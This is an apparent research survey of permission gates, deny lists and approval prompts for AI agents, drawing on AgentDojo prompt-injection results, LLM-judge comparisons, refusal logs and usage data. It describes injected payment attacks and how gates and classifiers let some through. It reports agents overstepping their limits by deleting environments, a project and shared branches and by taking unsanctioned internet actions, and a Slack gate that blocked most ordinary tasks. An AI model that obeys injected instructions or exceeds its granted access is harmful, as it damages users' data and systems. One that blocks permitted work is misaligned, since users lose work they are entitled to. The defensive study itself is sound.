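The drawback is easier to see in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also used for AgentCap. Its four sets of tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. AgentDojo doesn't supply a policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each set and compiled it. The main rule in every policy lets the agent act only on targets that the user named, such as a payee, a channel or a web address. The banking policy also permits payees from the account's history.

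| Tasks | Attacks that succeed, no gate | With gate | Tasks completed without an attack, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate made the agent nearly useless for Slack. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article a colleague posted, which requires opening a link the user never typed. The rule can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. In banking, users mostly name the payee or pay someone they have paid before, so the rule seldom interferes. The losses in banking and travel are within the margin of error, since these sets have only 16 and 20 tasks.

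One repair to the Slack policy blocked more attacks but left the agent completing fewer tasks. A compiled rule depended on a "recipient" argument that several tools didn't have, so it never matched calls to those tools. Before the repair, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. The compiler's check then replaced the condition with a broader one that matched. After the repair, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of the tasks.

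Planted instructions still had some effect even though the attacker's success rate was zero. In 8 of 288 banking runs with the gate, the agent made a payment the attacker had prompted, but to someone already in the account's history. The benchmark doesn't count these payments because the attacker's goal failed. The policy permitted them because its rule about requests is too broad and treats any payment to a known payee as requested, even if the user didn't ask for it.

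Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with other defences on the banking tasks, using the same agent model and attacks. One defence was Progent, which Tianneng Shi, Jingxuan He and colleagues published in 2025. Like a permission policy, Progent checks each call against rules on tool names and arguments, but a language model writes and updates the rules for each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
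|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With the two defences that only change the prompt, agents complete slightly less ordinary work, and about a third of the attacks still succeed. The three that restrict tools or calls stop many more attacks but reduce the amount of ordinary work completed further.

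Progent's own results are better than those in the new test. According to Yu and colleagues, the second version of the Progent paper reports that rules written by a model cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. With hand-written rules, attack success fell to zero. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the new test used a different model and only the banking tasks. It also omitted the hand-written rules, which Progent's public code doesn't include. The people who ran the new test built the competing system, but they used the same task data and scoring for both systems.

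The attacks that got past Progent show why the source of a rule matters. All 16 occurred in four tasks where the user didn't name the payee's account, such as a request to pay a bill stored in a file. Rules derived from such a request can't specify the right account, so the attacker's account passed. The NOMOS rule refused it because the user hadn't named it and it wasn't in the user's account history. For the same reason, the rule also refused the legitimate payment to the account printed on the bill. A person could check the account number, which is an argument for an ask rule here.

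Yu and colleagues report that another system, CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, cut attack success to zero for some models but lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. CaMeL and AgentCap can't be ranked from these figures because they ran with different models and policies.

### A program or a language model as judge

A harness could also give a language model the policy and let it decide each call. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying a policy: logic rules, ordinary code with risk scores, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All three received the same structured facts about tools and calls. The experiment used prepared cases, not live agents.

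One part asked which of 16 tools an organisation should admit. Eight were harmless, and eight were altered versions with hidden malicious behaviour. Using the tools' descriptions, system calls and observed effects, each method rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. When the authors added an analysis of the source code, the results diverged:

| Method | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
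|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 | 2 |
| Language model | 7 | 2 |
| Code with risk scores | 8 | 5 |

The source code revealed powers that legitimate administration tools share with malicious ones, such as running other programs, so more evidence led to more wrong refusals. These counts also understate the inconvenience, because the scoring counts admitting a harmless tool with restrictions as a correct decision. Even when the logic rules rejected no harmless tool, they restricted all eight.

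The other part had 20 scenarios in which a method had to allow or block a call, or a sequence of calls, for a particular task. All three methods decided every scenario correctly. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that each method implemented the intended policy.

Testing weakened versions of the methods was more informative. Without explicit rules in its prompt, the language model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right. The published scores imply that only six scenarios should have been allowed, and the model wrongly blocked four of them. Without its rules about combinations of calls, the ordinary code missed four forbidden sequences. In one example from the paper, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on an outside service. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they can send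 private data outside. A policy that checks each call separately, like the example with rules A to E, can't express a rule against the combination.

Ravindran and Deochake favour logic rules because people can inspect them and they always return the same answer for the same input, but they warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact produces the same wrong decision every time, as with the airline rule that blocked permitted cabin changes.

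Yu and colleagues tested a language model as judge with live agents. The judge read the whole conversation before each change. Agents completed 47.2% of the airline tasks with the judge and 47.6% with the gate, but the judge needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. With a smaller model run on the researchers' own machines as the judge, the chance of succeeding in all five trials was 16.0%, compared with 32.0% under the gate. In both studies, a capable model with full instructions judged about as well as fixed rules, but the rules were cheaper, faster and more repeatable.

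### Permissions that a task does not need

An over-broad allow rule causes no errors while the agent behaves well, so ordinary use seldom reveals it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for excess permissions by removing them. It examines the instruction file in a repository, which may tell an agent to perform operations that its task doesn't need. A language model translates the file's requests into a list of permissions, such as reading a certain file or connecting to a certain server. The agent then performs the same task once with all the permissions and once more for each permission, with only that permission removed, so a file with $n$ permissions needs $n+1$ runs.

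The instruction file stays the same in every run, and a sandbox enforces the permissions. If $A(C)$ is the set of operations that configuration $C$ allows, and $C^{-p}$ is the configuration without permission $p$, then $p$ is unnecessary for the task when

$$\text{Pass}(C) \;\wedge\; \text{Pass}(C^{-p}) \;\wedge\; A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C)$$

$\text{Pass}$ means that the agent's result passes the task's tests. The last condition requires that removing a permission reduces what the agent can access. Removing permission to read one file has no effect if another permission covers the whole directory, so a successful run would not show that the agent can complete the task without reading that file.

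The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, it took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 per file. However, every run used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same task, renaming a function in a small program. That task needs no network access or credentials, so a file that requires either is easy to catch. The paper doesn't compare the method with a simpler check that flags every request beyond the task's basic needs. Shi and colleagues note that a permission may be unnecessary for renaming a function and still be useful for other work.

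A team could run the same experiment on its own policy. Suppose it sets the default of the example policy to deny, removes rule A (`git *`), and has the agent try to fix a failing test. If the agent succeeds, that task didn't need git. If it fails, the team learns less, because the agent may have failed for another reason. If the agent needed only `git status`, removing the whole rule wouldn't show that the rest of `git *` was excessive, so the team would first have to split it into rules for separate subcommands.

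The results for single permissions also can't be added together. If either of two editing tools is enough for a task, each one tests as unnecessary, but removing both leaves the agent unable to edit.

### How far the results can be compared

The experiments differ in who wrote the policy and in what they compared it with:

| Experiment | Who wrote the policy | What ran | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
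| NOMOS on τ²-bench | the benchmark's authors | live agents | no gate, hand-written rules, a model as judge |
| NOMOS on AgentDojo | the experimenters | live agents | no gate, other defences |
| ToolGuardian | the experimenters | prepared cases | code, a language model |
| Aletheia | the authors of the tested files | a live agent on one task | the same run without one permission |
| Markdown Is Not a Firewall | the experimenter | live coding agents | no file, a neutral file |

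A policy fits a test better when the same people prepare both. Yu and colleagues knew AgentDojo's tasks and attacks when they wrote their policies, and they revised the banking policy after seeing it block ordinary work. They also designed some of the compiler's conditions and checks with the other three sets in view. Dhuri's gate blocked exactly the routes he had built as boundaries. The airline and shop results are better evidence of how a gate handles an organisation's existing policy, because those policies came with the benchmark and were written for another purpose.

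Fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who studies it. Yu and colleagues added an attack that uses a false claim of user approval. The attack did not achieve its goal in any of the 144 banking runs, though in 7 it diverted a payment to a known payee. The gate's developers wrote the attack themselves, and they call it an internal stress test, not an independent one.

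The percentages also measure different things. The shop's 6.9% is the share of changes that broke the policy, while Progent's 5.6% is the share of attacks that achieved their goal. Attempt rates also varied between experiments. In the banking tests with the gate, Gemma tried to carry out the attacker's request in 122 of 288 runs, while Dhuri's agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90. The models, tasks and pressure to misbehave differed, so a team can't use either rate to predict how often its own agents will try to break a rule.

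Neither τ²-bench nor Dhuri's experiment shows how people answer an ask rule. In τ²-bench, a model plays the customer who says yes or no, and Dhuri switched the approval prompts off.

None of these experiments compares two orders of precedence. The NOMOS rules can only block calls, so no allow rule competes with them and their order doesn't matter. Policy changes also get little attention. Aletheia removes permissions between runs, and Progent updates its rules during a task. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's third version uses a solver to classify each update as narrower or wider. Agenra checks whether a revision preserves existing work, but doesn't measure what agents do after the change.

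Researchers could fill this gap by giving the same agents the same tasks under rules A to E of the example policy, with strictest-wins in one group and last-match in the other. Both groups would start with the same decisions on the six example calls. Halfway through, the researchers would append the rule that allows `git push *` and count the forced pushes that run, the prompts and the completed tasks in each group. The table of precedence methods already shows which decisions would change, and the experiment would measure how often agents make the affected calls.

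## What records of real use show

In the experiments, researchers prepared the policies and, in most cases, nobody was there to answer permission prompts. In daily work, people write rules between other tasks, add to them when they notice a gap, and answer prompts while thinking about something else. Some of this is recorded in rule files and their revision histories, refusal logs, usage data and incident reports.

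### One deny list over five weeks

Shobhan Roy, a researcher in computational physics at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Programs like this often contain a research group's unpublished models, or licensed ones whose algorithms the group may not pass on. If the agent reads those files, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler has to read them to build the program. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes his attempt to give the compiler access and deny it to the agent, using the means available to an ordinary user.

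His deny list protected the same two paths throughout, a directory and a single file. Each rule named one command and one path. Over five weeks of ordinary use, he revised the list four times:

| | Rules | Different command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
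| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

Roy found fewer new commands to add over time, but that doesn't establish that the list was nearly complete, because a deny list permits any command it omits. He also notes that nobody can check a list this long by reading it.

The fourth revision added 30 rules but no new names. Fifteen commands on the list were denied for the directory but not for the file, although Roy wanted the same protection for both. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list for each path, and nothing compared the two lists.

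The rule language couldn't have prevented this. If $C_1$ is the set of commands denied for the directory and $C_2$ the set denied for the file, Roy needed

$$C_1 = C_2$$

But each rule in this language pairs one command with one path, and the engine uses it to decide one call at a time. No rule can express the requirement that the two paths get equal protection, because that requirement is about the list as a whole. A check for conflicts would also have missed the fault, because all the rules on the list have the same decision. A solver could have found it if someone had first written down the requirement. A replay would have found it only if the log contained one of the fifteen commands used on the file.

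Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected targets. In its simplest form, such a generator combines every command in a set $C$ with every target in a set $T$:

$$R = \{\, \text{deny}(c, t) : c \in C,\; t \in T \,\}$$

Because there is one list instead of two, a command added to $C$ applies to every target, and a new target gets all the existing commands. Reviewers can read the short inventory and the script instead of 586 rules, but a mistake in the script affects every target.

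The new arrangement still doesn't enforce what Roy wanted. A command missing from $C$ is now missing for both paths. More fundamentally, the rules match a command's text and a path, so they can't distinguish bytes that will end up in the compiler's output from bytes that will be shown to the model. One alternative is to keep the protected files under a second user account, which builds the program on request and returns a filtered reply. A reply of only "pass" or "fail" would leave the agent without the error messages it needs to correct its edits, but those messages may quote protected lines. Roy accepts the messages and warns that anyone with a similar setup should assume some protected content can leave through the build's output.

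### What the rules refused

To find out what the rules cost in daily work, Roy searched his transcripts from the second week of June to the end of July 2026 for the message that Claude Code returns when it refuses a command. In those seven weeks, it refused 64 calls. He sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Limits on where the agent may work, such as one directory on a remote machine | 28 |
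| Rules against deletion and other destructive commands | 26 |
| Deliberate tests of a boundary | 5 |
| Protected files | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

In 54 of the 64 cases, the agent had sent a compound command in which only one part matched a deny rule, and the harness refused the whole line. A typical line would have deleted the old build directory, configured a new build and compiled it, but the rule against deletion blocked all three steps.

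The long deny list for the two paths accounts for few of these refusals. The count of four is a minimum, because Roy assigned each refusal to one cause, checking the causes in a fixed order with protected files last. He reports that no refusal blocked ordinary work on those files, but he expects a very different record from a project that edits its protected files every day.

The counts come from one person's deployment, and no second rater checked the classification. Repeated attempts count separately, and refusals by the built-in file tools can't appear because Roy searched only for the message about commands. The transcripts also include his work on the article. He states that none of the counts supports a rate. A refusal rate would require the number of calls that ran, and a failure rate would require the harmful calls that no rule matched, which a log of refusals can't contain.

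### How often people approve

An ask rule protects something only if the person who answers the prompt is willing to refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure that secondary sources often repeat. The newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference could reflect a change in the users, the prompts or the way Anthropic counted.

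A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that concern a dangerous command, $u$ the share of those that users refuse, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. The overall refusal rate is then

$$R = q\,u + (1 - q)\,f$$

Anthropic's figure gives $R = 3\%$. This rate could come from a perfectly careful user who sees a dangerous command in 3% of prompts and refuses exactly those, or from a user who refuses 3% of prompts at random. Telling the two apart requires measuring $u$ directly.

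Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

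If $u$ were also 13.6% in ordinary use, and 1% of prompts were dangerous (an invented figure), dangerous commands would account for only 0.14 of the 3 percentage points of refusals, and the rest would be refusals of harmless commands.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who may read more carefully. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier. But the findings are consistent with a small independent survey taken before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026). Of the 16 agent users surveyed, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

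People do refuse other requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. But a plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and people may reject one because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. The figure shows that users don't approve everything by habit, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

### What this means for ask rules

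The invented replay log shows how a policy can use up people's attention. Of the 343 prompts under the current policy, 300 are for `npm test` and only 3 are for forced pushes. A developer would see a forced push about once in every 114 prompts, after approving many test runs.

Allowing `npm test` in a sandbox would remove 87% of the prompts. The remaining prompts would all be about pushes, and users might pay more attention to them. But in Anthropic's study, even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often makes an ask rule more useful but not reliable, so ask rules suit calls where a mistaken approval does little damage.

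Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the policy. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in the prompt-skipping mode. Users may therefore replace an ask rule added for safety with a broad saved approval, or skip its prompt entirely.

Anthropic's own answer is auto mode, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, but in an earlier test it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

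In auto mode, Claude Code still applies permission rules, except for allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. These rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete, so some broad rules may stay active in auto mode.

### How common broad allow rules are

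According to a post by Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which have almost the same effect because an interpreter can run any program. Such broad rules are common, but the post's wording leaves their exact share unclear. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, 48% of active users have a broad rule. If they are shares of the users who wrote an allow rule for shell commands, about 24% of active users do.

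Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, pointed out that agents' configuration files record the permissions people grant, and suggested that researchers compare projects by those permissions. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, scanned 2,660 public repositories that had at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as skills and MCP servers. In 67 of them (2.5%), a settings file allowed either every shell command or a program that can run others, such as an interpreter. Those 67 were 12.6% of the 533 repositories that had hooks or settings files.

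Skills can also approve tools in advance, and 101 of the repositories had skills that gave broad approval. In Claude Code, this approval lasts only until the user's next message, and ask and deny rules still apply. In total, 165 repositories (6.2%) contained a broad approval of at least one of the two kinds.

The survey's scanner first found 83 repositories with broad rules in their settings, but 16 were removed before the survey reported its result. The scanner had counted rules that allow the file-search program `find` with any arguments, because `find` can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule doesn't approve those uses. Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to check the scanner, but it contained the same mistake. The scanner also ignores some rules for git, so it might miss a repository that contains rule A of the example policy, `git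 *`.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found declared permissions in only 31 (0.5%) of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. The comparison is uneven because many of the agent files are instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which wouldn't be expected to contain permission rules. Madatha calls the figure indicative, since his parser found so few cases that a handful of errors would change it. He also found that 58% of the agent files had been committed once and never revised, though half of them were less than about four months old.

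The surveys and Anthropic's figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counts users, while the surveys count repositories, regardless of how many users each has. Researchers can also see only published files, and a developer's personal settings and saved approvals normally stay on the developer's machine. The survey results are therefore a poor guide to the rules in force on a typical machine. None of these sources shows how many broad rules were mistakes, because a developer may deliberately allow every Python program inside a sandbox.

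### Access that exceeded the task

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one region. According to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the failure. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

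Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about who or what was to blame, but Amazon's account describes overly broad permissions. Those permissions came from the engineer's cloud role, not from a list of rules for tool calls, so a review of the agent's rule file alone might have missed them. According to Gizmodo, the Financial Times also reported that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people. If so, that second safeguard didn't stop this change.

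For a wider view, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. One report can have several causes:

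| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A policy, command filter or sandbox failed to prevent the harm | 147 |
| A fixed policy was too permissive or too restrictive for the task | 130 |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The second row combines opposite problems, because an overly strict policy can also lead to harm. In one report, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

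### Four different faults

"The agent had too much access" can describe at least four faults, each with a different repair. Call 4 of the example policy, the forced push with its option at the end, could run without a prompt because of any of them:

| Fault | How call 4 could run | Similar case in the records | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between rules | someone appends `allow git push *` in a last-match engine, and it overrides rule B | none | change the order or remove the new rule |
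| Over-broad rule | someone deletes rule B, and rule A allows every git command | the AWS engineer's role | narrow the rule |
| Missing rule | no rule covers pushes, and the default is allow | Roy's fifteen commands | add the rule |
| Policy not enforced | the harness never loads the file, or the user turns the rules off | the Cursor user's deletion protection | check what is in force |

To find the fault, an investigator can first check whether the engine evaluated the call under the intended policy and, if it did, list every rule that matched. A restrictive rule that matched but lost to an allow rule indicates a conflict. If only an allow rule matched, it was probably too broad, and if nothing matched, a rule was missing. Whether a fault counts as an over-broad rule or a missing one depends on what the rule's author intended, since a team that deliberately allowed `git *` would see the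 fault as a missing exception.

An unenforced policy is easy to overlook because the policy file itself looks correct. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code refuses to start a session if an organisation's managed settings contain malformed JSON. But if the developer's account lacks permission to read the settings file, the session starts without it, and the only sign is a line in the diagnostic output. Checking that the file is on every machine therefore doesn't confirm that the policy is in force.

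None of these incident accounts lists a conflict between rules as a cause. Such conflicts may rarely cause harm, or the evidence may be missing, since few accounts include the full list of rules. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agents that exceeded their instructions, an agent deleted branches on a shared git server after misreading an instruction. The published account doesn't include the rules in force at the time, so a reader can't tell whether one was too broad or missing.

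### Why incident counts are not rates

The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues are evidence that certain failures can happen, but the number of reports doesn't show how often they happen, because people don't report harmless sessions or leaks they don't notice. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but that could be because Claude Code has more users or its users report problems more often.

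Vendors have more complete data, but the figures they publish may cover only a narrow set of sessions. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions could be far lower. Users also chose the mode themselves, perhaps based on how risky the work was.

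Tests have a known number of runs, so they can give a rate. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, without escaping the sandbox. Bhushan attributes this to access that was broader than the agents' intended authority. The rate of 10 in 122 is specific to that exercise, with its models and its open internet connection. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, a team would have to log every call its agents make, including those that run without a permission prompt, and check a random sample for harm.
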